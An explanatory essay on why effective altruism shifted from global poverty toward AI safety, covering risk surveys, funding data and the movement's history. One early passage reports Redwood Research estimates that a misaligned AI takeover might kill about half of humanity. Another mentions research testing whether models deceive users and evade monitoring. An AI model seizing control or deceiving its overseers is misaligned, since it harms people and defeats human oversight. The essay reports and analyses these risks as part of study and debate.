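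For a newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gives this a 2% chance of happening by 2100 if AI progress until 2030 is slow. The figure is 10% if progress is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

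Neither survey measures extinction alone. A catastrophe might kill only a tenth of humanity, and disempowerment might kill nobody or nearly everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would, in expectation, kill about half of the people alive at the time, and that it would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He argues that AI systems with total power would kill people as a side effect of industrial expansion unless they cared at least slightly about keeping people alive, but that caring slightly might be enough because keeping them alive would take so few resources. He calls the subject very speculative.

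By Greenblatt's numbers, lowering the chance of a takeover by one in a million saves about 4,100 people alive today, and is as cost-effective as aid only if it costs no more than about $20 million. Whether a takeover kills people matters less to a longtermist, who may consider one that spares everyone nearly as bad as extinction because humanity would no longer control its future.

Even so, the reduction needed to match aid is tiny next to most of these estimates. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker linked to effective altruism, gave $157 million for technical research on AI safety. That money could have saved about 31,000 lives through GiveWell. To do as much good for present people, the research had to lower the chance of extinction by about four in a million. That is one part in 13,000 of the risk for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, and about one part in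 260 for someone who puts it at 0.1%.

A change of four in a million sounds easy to achieve, which is much of the argument's appeal. But nobody could detect a change that small, and a donor who believes the research achieved it cannot find out whether it achieved a hundredth as much or made matters worse.

### Can more money still help?

Jacob Davis makes three objections to the case for AI safety in *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacobin, November 2026). Effective altruists look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, meaning that more effort would make progress on them. Davis argues that AI safety is not tractable, because no robust technical plan for safe AI exists or is likely to exist soon. He also argues that it is not neglected, because the AI company Anthropic had just gone public at a value of around $1.5 trillion. Finally, he thinks that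 most technical safety research also makes AI more capable, contrary to its funders' aims.

The point about neglect is weak as he states it. Investors value Anthropic for the products it sells, and most of the money behind an AI company pays for building AI. The host of the podcast Into AI Safety, in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* (2025), put 2024 spending on AI safety at about $180 million, against $150 billion of private investment in AI. Still, neglect matters to a donor mainly because the best opportunities tend to be funded first. If the first billion dollars bought most of the easy progress, the next reduction in risk could cost many times more, and a favourable estimate from before 2022 would be a poor guide to what a donation does now.

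In the interview, Thorstad said that effective altruists had moved very large sums away from saving lives at $5,000 each. He added that because they care about what the next dollar does, they have "a pretty high bar for justifying" taking money from programmes with such good evidence.

Coefficient Giving had addressed the doubt about tractability before Davis wrote. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026, Alexander Berger writes that better AI made empirical safety research more tractable, and that progress now depended mostly on funding and talent, rather than on finding useful lines of research. His organisation called for proposals and raised its grants for technical safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

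This is a reasonable answer to part of the objection. When Beckstead, Singer and Wage wrote in 2013, nobody could run experiments on systems like today's. Researchers can now test whether a model deceives its users or whether a monitoring method catches it. A field can also make progress without a complete plan, and a donor who needs to remove one part in 13,000 of the risk does not need one. Berger's view also carries some weight because he spent most of his time at the organisation on global health and wellbeing, and was at first sceptical that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought.

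But the letter explains his change of mind mostly by how fast AI has advanced, which is evidence that the problem is urgent but not much evidence about whether money can solve it. He is also defending his own organisation's grants. The letter also measures success differently in the two fields. For global health, it counts over 100,000 lives saved. For AI safety, its main example is MATS, a training programme that has grown from five fellows to around 100 at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. These are results, but nobody can yet estimate how much training researchers reduces the probability of extinction.

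GiveWell's figure of 86,000 children saved is also an estimate, but its staff can draw on trials in which some villages received nets and others did not, and on death rates that governments and researchers measure every year. Someone would therefore notice if nets stopped working. A donor who funds a useless line of AI safety research might not find out until a catastrophe happens, and if none happens, the donor won't know whether the research helped prevent one.

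Davis's third objection, that safety research may also make AI more capable, is more serious than the other two because it means a grant could do more harm than good. He names research on interpretability, which tries to understand what happens inside a model, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He says both have improved performance considerably without solving alignment. Suppose that a $41 million grant lowers the chance of extinction by two in a million through safer methods, but raises it by one in a million by bringing dangerous systems sooner. The grant then only just matches aid. If the two numbers are reversed, it causes 8,200 deaths in expectation. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts think speed matters, since their median estimate of the risk is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow.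 The objection is weaker against work on regulation, security or independent testing, which need not make any model more capable.

### Where future people change the answer

In a comment under Alexander's post, MacAskill agreed that the danger would be enormously important even to people who cared only about the next 20 years. But he worried about persuading people of AI risk by appealing to their own survival, because they might notice how much AI could do for them if it went well, decide that the danger was small by comparison, and want to build it faster.

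About 60 million people die every year, or 0.7% of those alive. Suppose that safe, advanced AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths. If making it safer delayed it by a year, up to 60 million people alive today would die who could have been saved. Someone who counts only present people should then accept the delay only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, someone who counts those lives too should accept the delay for a reduction of about 0.06 points. Few people expect AI to prevent so many deaths so quickly, but the two views would still disagree about some delays if the benefit were smaller.

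Governments could also build refuges, which are self-sufficient colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would restart civilisation after a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley point out that refuges would do little for the present generation, most of whom would be outside when the catastrophe came. They think governments should fund refuges only to the extent that present people are willing to pay for the sake of future generations.

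## Why did effective altruists turn from poverty toward AI?

Some effective altruists were worried about AI from the start. They came from a separate circle of bloggers and researchers who took up effective altruism in the early 2010s. In 2014 and 2015 Holden Karnofsky, who was advising the movement's largest donors, came to share their view. Many members followed more slowly, as AI improved. AI risk tied with global poverty as members' highest priority only in the 2024 survey.

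### A sceptic at GiveWell

Karnofsky met the circle in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. Its members wrote on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, mostly about how to reason better. Many supported Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky was working on the value alignment problem, or how to give a very powerful AI system aims that fit human values. Others, including Carl Shulman, told Karnofsky about Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk is the most promising way to do good.

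Karnofsky describes his reaction in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (September 2016). He enjoyed the ideas but didn't act on them. He felt unqualified to judge them, so he looked for endorsements from relevant experts. He found hardly any, and supposed that the experts had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish. Most of the MIRI supporters he met argued that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. Karnofsky rejected this argument. In 2012 he published a long critique. His best guess at the experts' objection was that future AI systems would be tools that people use, rather than agents that pursue their own goals.

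Karnofsky knew the argument from future generations for about seven years without giving it much weight. He changed his mind when he found the experts lacked the objections he had imagined. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he began to hear that AI researchers were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions and had no particular reason for dismissing them.

In 2014 Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that machines far more intelligent than people could escape our control and cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it came out. He thought its message was much like MIRI's and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it won a good deal of praise. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment problem, and none of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 persuaded him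 that his old view had been wrong. He was also learning more about machine learning, where new methods suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people would struggle to see how either worked.

This corrected a mistake in Karnofsky's earlier reasoning, but it is only modest evidence that the danger is real, because researchers who have never thought about a question are unlikely to have good reasons either to object or to agree. Karnofsky concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. He therefore came to rely on their judgement, which he had once doubted.

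### How the largest funder adopted AI

Coefficient Giving's official history begins in 2011, when Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were setting up a foundation called Good Ventures and asked GiveWell for advice. According to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*, Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* had inspired the couple. Together with GiveWell, they created GiveWell Labs to look for the best ways to give away millions or billions of dollars in any field.

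GiveWell Labs began to explore catastrophic risks and scientific research in 2013. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, announced GiveWell Labs' new name and said it was becoming "extremely different" from GiveWell's work on charities for the global poor. The two organisations formally separated in June 2017, according to GiveWell.

The staff began a brief investigation of AI risk in January 2014. The following year they helped to fund the Future of Life Institute's research programme on the subject, with most of the money coming from Elon Musk. In May 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He expected the effects to be good on the whole but worried about misuse and catastrophic accidents. His greatest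 doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so far in advance, but he now thought researchers could.

Karnofsky mostly argued that AI might have large effects within two decades and that few people were preparing for them. He multiplied probabilities by stakes, as Beckstead, Singer and Wage had in 2013, but he started from a 10% chance, not a tiny one. By his account, the staff of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, also expected to defend probabilities of at least 1% or 10%.

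To test their view, the staff asked to speak to 35 AI researchers they did not know well, and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But most of the researchers had spent little time on the question, and a few prominent people the staff suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

Nick Beckstead, first author on the 2013 essay, had moved from the Future of Humanity Institute to Open Philanthropy, and he and Karnofsky shared a house. Beckstead was also in charge of Open Philanthropy's grants to help the effective altruism community grow. Open Philanthropy was now paying to enlarge the community that had persuaded it to take AI seriously.

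Karnofsky thought that his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part. People are not very reliable judges of what influenced them, but he had known members of the circle since 2007 and resisted their arguments for years, so friendship alone can't explain the change. Friendship probably does help to explain why effective altruists settled on AI. Someone convinced by the 2013 essay could as easily have worked on asteroids or nuclear weapons, but Yudkowsky and his supporters, who were part of the same social circle, had spent years thinking about AI.

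The donors' preferences explain less of the shift than critics often suppose. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Musk was interested in AI risk early on, but Moskovitz and Tuna mattered more to effective altruism, and they had come to philanthropy through a book about poverty and gone to a poverty charity evaluator for advice. Their giving, however, made a great deal of money depend on a few people's judgement. Karnofsky writes that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave "key individuals" major weight, himself included, so his change of mind had far larger effects than an ordinary donor's would have.

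### What the wider pledge changed

Giving What We Can opened its pledge to all causes in the same period, but the wording shows that this was mostly a step toward animals rather than AI. *GWWC Pledge History* (2023) compares archived copies of the pledge. By June 2014 members promised to help people in developing countries "now and in the years to come", rather than only to fight poverty. By January 2015 they promised simply to "improve the lives of others".

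The mid-2014 version of the pledge already covered future people. A member could donate to prevent a catastrophe if this seemed the best way to help people in developing countries. When Giving What We Can proposed the last change, it told members that the new wording would probably make no difference to people concerned about the future, and that some such people had already joined. But anyone who thought that ending factory farming did the most good could not honestly have taken the old pledge.

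The organisation also had a practical reason. MacAskill and Singer were both about to publish books on effective altruism, and the organisation wanted new supporters to have one standard commitment, whatever their cause. It promised to keep evaluating only poverty charities.

One commenter strongly objected, arguing that nearly everyone who takes morality seriously agrees that helping people in desperate poverty is good, while most people find the case for animals or existential risk much less obvious. He thought the focus on poverty therefore gave the movement credibility and attracted people who did not accept its other ideas. He feared that Giving What We Can would keep its mission as a façade while insiders came to believe that poverty was not the most important part of its work. The organisation's representative replied that members who gave elsewhere still cared about extreme poverty,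 and that the change would not affect its research.

### The critics of 2015

The disagreement became public the next summer. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, attended the Effective Altruism Global conference at Google's offices in California from 31 July to 2 August 2015. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reprinted the opening of his report. He agreed with the movement's aims but left worried that AI was displacing poverty as a cause.

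Matthews made two main criticisms. First, he argued that the reasoning used to put AI risk ahead of global poverty could justify almost anything. Extracts in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) show attendees telling him that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk mattered more than global poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. Second, he thought the movement's ideas increasingly reflected its members' "class position and interests", a complaint quoted in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). Many members worked in technology and had concluded that the world needed more computer science.

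The Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan raised similar worries in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books. She accepted that the movement's methods worked well for controlled programmes such as deworming, and she started donating to GiveDirectly halfway through the book. But she argued that the more uncertain the numbers are, the less a calculation adds to ordinary judgement, and the more easily people can use it to reach the answer they want. She was not surprised that Silicon Valley liked a theory that gave its own work "overwhelming humanitarian significance".

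Srinivasan also thought that effective altruists had made Singer's argument less demanding. If buying luxuries is as wrong as letting a child drown, people in rich countries have to change their lives completely, but MacAskill asked for a tenth of their income and told them they could stay comfortable. She objected that the movement did not address causes of poverty such as debt, war and the exploitation of labour. The opening post of a thread on the movement's forum, *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, described her review as some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time.

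Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, with contributions from Beckstead and others, replied to Matthews in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They said that people focused on AI were in the minority, but that the right number of people working on it was well above zero. Some conference attendees had described poverty as a "rounding error", which the staff called indefensible. They argued that fighting poverty also helps the long-term future, because people with less hunger and disease would be better educated and more productive. One speaker at the conference had argued that poverty should be the top priority, and published the talk as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Scott Alexander replied that he thought Matthews had been too ready to assume tiny probabilities.

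Karnofsky reported that MIRI's staff relied on fairly large probabilities, which also answers the criticism about arithmetic as it applies to the researchers. The criticism still applies to the attendees Matthews quoted, who argued from tiny probabilities. Karnofsky had heard the same argument from MIRI's supporters years earlier, so the people Matthews met were not the only ones making it.

The point about class and interests is harder to assess. It can explain why programmers found the argument attractive, but it doesn't show whether the argument was sound. Many of the same people had also been giving money to protect African children from malaria. Still, the point is a good reason to seek outsiders' views, as Karnofsky did the following spring. The movement assured people that AI was a minority interest, which was true in 2015 but not for long afterward.

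### MacAskill and longtermism

MacAskill was among those who changed their minds. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* reports that in 2012 his Centre for Effective Altruism shared offices with the Future of Humanity Institute. The case for longtermism left him "cold" when he first heard it, because real people had real problems, but others gradually persuaded him. His centre launched the Global Priorities Project in 2014 and a research foundation called Forethought in 2018, both concerned with the long-term future. Toby Ord, with whom he had founded Giving What We Can, published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, in 2020.

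The shared offices gave the longtermists many opportunities to make their case, and both groups already compared options by expected value. The movement's founders had also trained themselves to accept surprising conclusions when the numbers supported them. Someone who has agreed that a stranger's distance doesn't matter, and that a charity's results matter more than its appeal, has fewer reasons than most people to dismiss Bostrom's argument.

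MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, summarises the book's case in three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. MacAskill wanted to write the book that would have convinced him ten years earlier. To decide what to work on, he multiplies how valuable a change would be by how long it would last and how unlikely it would be to happen otherwise. He thinks civilisation is unusually easy to shape now, partly because its values may soon be fixed in place by advanced AI.

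MacAskill's longest historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Michael Plant doubts this, because similar ideas tend to occur to many people at about the same time. He adds that even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner, that is a short time on the scale of MacAskill's book, which is subtitled "A Million-Year View". Plant also says people already have reason to care about MacAskill's practical priorities, including AI, pandemics and war. If so, many readers could have accepted MacAskill's advice without accepting longtermism.

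The New Republic's reviewer noticed that MacAskill defends the weaker form of longtermism in the main text and leaves the strong form to an appendix, and saw this as marketing. It may have been, but the weaker form also had more support among effective altruists.

### FTX

By 2022 the movement had far more money and influence than when Matthews first encountered it. That year, in *How effective altruism went from a niche movement*, he contrasted the "small clique of philosophy nerds" of its early years with a multi-billion-dollar complex that hoped to influence American politics. Much of the new money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He had met MacAskill as a student and then gone into finance to give his earnings away.

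In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for projects that might improve the long-term future, including work on AI safety and pandemics. Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run the fund, and MacAskill advised it. In November FTX collapsed, its customers could not get their money back, and the fund's whole team resigned. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

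Beckstead and Matt Wage both went on to work on or fund protection against risks from AI, which their essay with Singer had not mentioned. In 2018 Wage joined the committee that ran the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many AI safety researchers. Beckstead later co-founded the Secure AI Project, which promotes laws on AI safety.

AI and animal welfare were the only causes whose ratings among effective altruists rose between 2022 and 2024, even though FTX's money disappeared. This suggests that the wishes of rich donors were not the main cause of the turn, since interest in AI might otherwise have faded with the money. The evidence is inconclusive, because Good Ventures was still funding AI safety and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed.

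### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours, the movement's careers charity, also turned toward AI in stages. In its early years it was best known for advising graduates to earn high salaries in finance and donate them. By 2015, Srinivasan noted, it had become more cautious about harmful banking jobs and was recommending technology start-ups and management consulting, among other careers. It has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, though it kept producing podcasts and articles on many other causes.

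On 20 March 2025, Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the organisation would shift its effort to helping people work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Niel Bowerman had become chief executive in January 2024, after a long period of interim leadership that followed FTX's collapse, according to 80,000 Hours' review of those years.

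The main reason was that staff at 80,000 Hours thought companies might plausibly build such AI by 2030, far sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier, and before governments had settled on laws for it. In the full announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, they said the organisation would leave its old articles online but do little or no research on careers in other areas and less to build the effective altruism community. They accepted that this would leave other causes more neglected. They described the decision as a bet and said their values had not changed.

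One critic complained that the organisation was treating the search for the best cause as finished. Koehler, one of its senior staff, replied that people trying to do the most good always have to aim at some more specific goal. That is true, as it was when effective altruists aimed at malaria. But a charity that stops investigating other careers is less likely to notice if it has made a mistake.

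The dates suggest that progress in AI explains the later part of the shift better than its start. 80,000 Hours put AI at the top of its list in 2016, when the best systems could play board games and Atari games but could not hold a sensible conversation, so it must have relied mainly on arguments about the future. It did not focus on AI alone until 2025, when it could point to what existing systems could do.

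### What members think

Rethink Priorities regularly surveys the movement's members. In 2015, global poverty was clearly their top cause. In *EA Survey 2019 Series*, it was still the most popular cause among 1,687 respondents, followed by climate change and then AI, which had been second in 2018. *EA Survey* reports that members surveyed in 2022 would have given 29.7% of the movement's resources to global health and development, 23.2% to AI risk, 16% to other existential risks, and most of the rest to animals.

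The 2024 survey had about 1,850 responses. According to Pedersen and Moss in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, about 70% of respondents considered AI a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health. AI was a top priority for 35%, global health for 30%, animal welfare for 21% and biosecurity for 15%.

The answers depended heavily on how engaged people were. Highly engaged members would have given 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term, while less engaged members would have given 29.7% and 45.8%. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that engagement was by far the strongest predictor of members' priorities, ahead of age and gender. Moss and Schmiess had found the same pattern in 2020. Anyone who knows the movement mainly through its most active members will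 therefore overestimate how far the rest have turned to AI.

The gap has several possible explanations. People may hear more arguments about AI as they become more involved. Those already worried about AI may have more reason to get involved, since the movement has many jobs for them. Others may lose interest and leave. The surveys cannot tell these explanations apart because they do not follow the same people from year to year.

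Many effective altruists changed their minds about which cause to prioritize. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* reports that 42% of respondents had switched cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty (about 24% of all respondents), and 54% had moved toward reducing catastrophic risks or improving the long-term future (about 23% of all respondents). Most respondents had stayed with their original cause, so the movement also changed through who joined and who left.

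Agreement with longtermism fell very slightly between 2022 and 2024, while AI's rating rose. In 2024, respondents on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the very long-term future matters most when doing good, though they divided into two camps. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a different sample of members who were similarly lukewarm about making longtermist causes the main focus. So the recent rise in AI's rating cannot be the result of more people coming to value future generations. Faster progress in AI is a more likely explanation, because it gives people who care only about the present a reason to worry too.

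A reader of the 2024 survey results asked whether AI risk should count as a longtermist cause if people expected the danger within ten years. David Moss, one of the survey's authors, replied that those who rated AI highly also gave almost twice as much to longtermist causes. This does not quite settle the question, because the survey's label for those causes included "global catastrophic risks", which somebody worried about the next decade might well choose. But people who agreed that the long-term future matters most were also much more likely to prioritise AI. Concern for future generations therefore still helps to predict which members care most about AI, even if it does not explain why their number has grown.

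### From VillageReach to Anthropic

Dario Amodei gave to global health long before he became head of Anthropic. In 2010 he was a physics student at Princeton and had been donating to charities in poor countries since 2006. In *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, Amodei (2010) explained to GiveWell's readers how he chose where to give $10,000.

Amodei had narrowed the choice to Stop TB, which helped governments treat tuberculosis, and VillageReach, which improved vaccine delivery to children. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach prevented an infant's death for about $545, and that Stop TB prevented a death for between $150 and $750. Amodei thought an adult's death was worse than an infant's, which counted in favour of Stop TB. He also considered how well each charity did its work and what incentives his gift would create, and he gave all the money to VillageReach. He told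 himself that the decision deserved as much care as buying something for $10,000.

The post shows that one of the most powerful people in AI once carefully practised the movement's original method, but it is about poverty and health, so it cannot show that effective altruism led him to AI. Karnofsky moved more directly from one field to the other. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and joined Anthropic the following year.

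Many people now work on AI safety without having been involved in effective altruism. Olvera (2026) writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that AI safety has its own training programmes and is becoming a separate movement, and that much of effective altruism still has nothing to do with AI. Singer's argument also still brings in recruits. Levov attended effective altruism's New York conference in October 2025 and reported in *Getting Good* (2026) that for many young effective altruists the turning point was hearing about the child in the pond.

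## How much of the movement's money now goes to AI safety?

AI safety probably received a fifth to a quarter of the money that effective altruist organisations moved in 2025. This is an inference, because nobody has published a total for AI alone. The best estimate for the whole sector is that about 30% went to reducing catastrophic risks of every kind, and most of that seems to have gone to AI. Global health still received about half. At Coefficient Giving, catastrophic risks are the largest area of funding and global health is second, so AI's share depends a good deal on whether one counts only that funder or the whole sector.

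### The record since 2012

The figures below come from counts that used different methods. Those for 2012 to 2015 are sums of Good Ventures' and Open Philanthropy's published grants. For 2019, 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) also includes money from GiveWell's other donors and a guess at what smaller donors gave. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) estimated the 2024 figures from a survey of more than 60 organisations that evaluate charities or raise money for them, and *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) did the same for 2025. Giving What We Can staff wrote both memos.

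| Year | Whose money | Total | Global health | AI and other catastrophic risks | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Good Ventures | $3m | $2m (65%) | none | none |
| 2013 | Good Ventures | $3m | $2.6m (84%) | none | none |
| 2014 | Good Ventures | $30m | $22m (74%) | none | none |
| 2015 | Good Ventures | $35m | $27m (78%) | $2m (6%) | none |
| 2019 | Main funders | $416m | $185m (44%) | $92m (22%) | $55m (13%) |
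| 2024 | Whole sector | $1.2bn | $600m (50%) | $240m (20%) | $85m (7%) |
| 2025 | Whole sector | $2bn | $1bn (50%) | $600m (30%) | $200m (10%) |

The dollar amounts in the last two rows are approximate because they come from multiplying rounded shares by rounded totals. Moore made the 2025 split by cause with help from Claude, an AI model, and calls it rough.

The first AI grant on the list was $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute in August 2015. Good Ventures gave about as much that year to criminal justice reform. Grants for farm animals began in February 2016, with $2.5 million for three groups pressing companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

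By 2019 AI received about $40 million a year, roughly the same as biosecurity and less than farm animal welfare. 80,000 Hours concluded that it wasn't fair to say that AI dominated the movement. But AI accounted for 18% of the work done by the most engaged members, and global poverty for 6%. If each person's work is valued at $100,000 a year, a figure that 80,000 Hours says could be wrong by a factor of ten, AI received 13% of the movement's combined money and labour and global poverty 30%. People at a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders thought AI should get 28% and global poverty 9%.

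By August 2022, FTX's foundation had granted about $97 million to longtermist projects, more than twice the total of the grants Open Philanthropy had published for such work that year. Only about $20 million of this was for AI, while $30 million went to biosecurity. The money stopped in November. Using *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a dataset compiled by an Effective Altruism Forum member called Jacco, a reader calculated that grants for longtermist causes were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022 after inflation, compared with 9% lower for global health and 23% lower for animals.

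The share of the movement's money going to catastrophic risks was about the same in 2024 as in 2019, although AI overtook global poverty among members' top priorities over those years. The amount going to catastrophic risks still more than doubled, because total funding nearly tripled.

### The jump in 2025

Part of the rise from 20% to 30% may come from a change in categories. In the 2024 estimate, about 10% of the money goes to meta charities, which raise funds for other charities, recruit people or support work on a problem indirectly in other ways. The 2025 estimate has no such category. If Moore counted most of that spending under catastrophic risks in 2025, the comparable figure for 2024 was already close to 30%.

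The amount grew from $240–360 million in 2024, depending on whether meta charities are counted, to about $600 million in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from Coefficient Giving, which was still called Open Philanthropy in 2024. That year it moved about $650 million, with 20% ($130 million) going to catastrophic risks and another 20% ($130 million) to meta charities. In 2025 it moved about $1 billion, and half of that ($500 million) went to catastrophic risks. All the other funders together gave about $100 million in each year.

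Some of those other funders concentrate on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated about $34 million in 2025, including roughly $29 million for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity. But the largest of them mostly support other causes. GiveWell gives only to global health and development. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs, moved about $180 million to causes that Moore counts. Its catastrophic-risk programme took in $10.8 million, even after giving to the programme had grown by 277% in a year.

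Technical research is the part of AI funding whose growth outsiders can measure best. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety more than tripled in 2025, from $46 million to $157 million. It made more than 200 of these grants that year, averaging under $800,000 each. The team had changed its approval process to decide faster after what Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calls a slow start in 2024.

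The extra $111 million accounts for between 30% and 46% of the growth in Coefficient Giving's spending on catastrophic risks, depending on how one counts the meta charities. The rest must have gone to areas such as AI policy, training and pandemic protection, but Berger gives no totals for these in his letter.

AI's own share is therefore uncertain. It is at least about 9% of the sector's money, which is the combined share of Coefficient Giving's technical grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI grants, and at most the 30% that goes to all catastrophic risks. In 2019 AI received a little under half of the money for catastrophic risks. If it now receives between two-thirds and four-fifths, its share of the whole is between 20% and 24%. That range is a guess, but a much lower one would be hard to reconcile with how fast technical grants have grown.

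A reader asked Jacco whether AI had also displaced funding for other catastrophic risks. Jacco looked at Open Philanthropy's grants and found that funding for AI had risen, while funding for the other areas was about the same as in the previous five years. This puzzled the reader, because several well-known groups that study a wider range of catastrophes had shrunk, including the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which had to make large cuts. Steady funding for pandemic work could hide losses among organisations concerned with nuclear war or food supply. Jacco's quick breakdown also left out other funders, whose priorities may have changed more.

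The 2026 figures could be quite different. GiveWell reported in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (July 2026) that it had already committed over $400 million in grants that year, almost as much as in all of 2025, and expected to approach or pass $1 billion by December. Coefficient Giving also planned to give much more. GiveWell wrote in late 2025 that an expected $175 million for its recommendations would be a little over a tenth of Coefficient Giving's 2026 total, which implies somewhat less than $1.75 billion. But Berger warned in March that AI grants might not increase dramatically in 2026, because his staff would prioritise creating organisations that could absorb more money later. AI's share could therefore fall even if its funding grows.

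### Why the counts disagree

Jacob Davis reports a much less even split in Jacobin. By his figures, Coefficient Giving made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly to AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. He took the numbers from the EA Grants Database, a website that opened in February 2026 and collects the grants that major funders publish.

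For the same funder and year, Moore estimates about 50% for catastrophic risks and 35% for global health. In dollars, that is about $500 million for catastrophic risks, close to Davis's $490 million, and about $350 million for global health, more than twice Davis's figure.

Two things could explain most of the gap. One is the grants that Coefficient Giving makes on GiveWell's advice, which GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) puts at $128 million in the year to January 2026. Anyone who combines the two funders' records has to assign these grants to one funder to avoid counting them twice, and assigning them to GiveWell understates Coefficient Giving's spending on health. The other is labelling. Good Ventures lists a 2025 grant of $550,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for devices that chlorinate drinking water, under scientific research. It lists a $282,000 grant for health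 surveys in India under public health policy. A total of only the grants labelled "global health and development" would miss both.

Davis's total is also too low. Coefficient Giving reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, so at least $160 million is missing from his figure. The funder publishes some grants months late and others never. Its total includes over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the previous year's amount, and some of that money may not appear in the public list. Soon after the EA Grants Database opened, a user noticed that it showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September 2025, although the funder's site had newer ones. The database's creator corrected this, but an outside database can't include grants that the funder doesn't publish.

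Late publication had already misled Jacco in 2025. Jacco had combined the grant lists of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds with summary figures from Animal Charity Evaluators. To avoid double counting, Jacco removed Open Philanthropy grants that were also in GiveWell's list, then converted everything to 2025 dollars. The lists for 2025 were incomplete. GiveWell's seemed complete to the end of June, so Jacco doubled the total for the first half of the year.

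The result showed funding declining steadily since 2022, with global health apparently losing money to AI. Readers soon found problems with it. GiveWell expected to grant $350 million in 2025, about $155 million more than the doubled figure. Open Philanthropy's list might have omitted up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy, which were growing, weren't in the data. Jacco added the available figures and withdrew the conclusion that funding was falling. *Historical EA funding data* now carries a warning that its latest numbers are not comparable with the earlier ones.

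GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025, more than twice what Jacco had first estimated by doubling six months of grants. That method is reasonable only if a funder spends evenly through the year, and these funders don't. Timing also affects the published record for 2015. Good Ventures' largest gifts to GiveWell's top charities that winter, worth $44 million, are dated January 2016. Including them in 2015 would more than double that year's total for global health.

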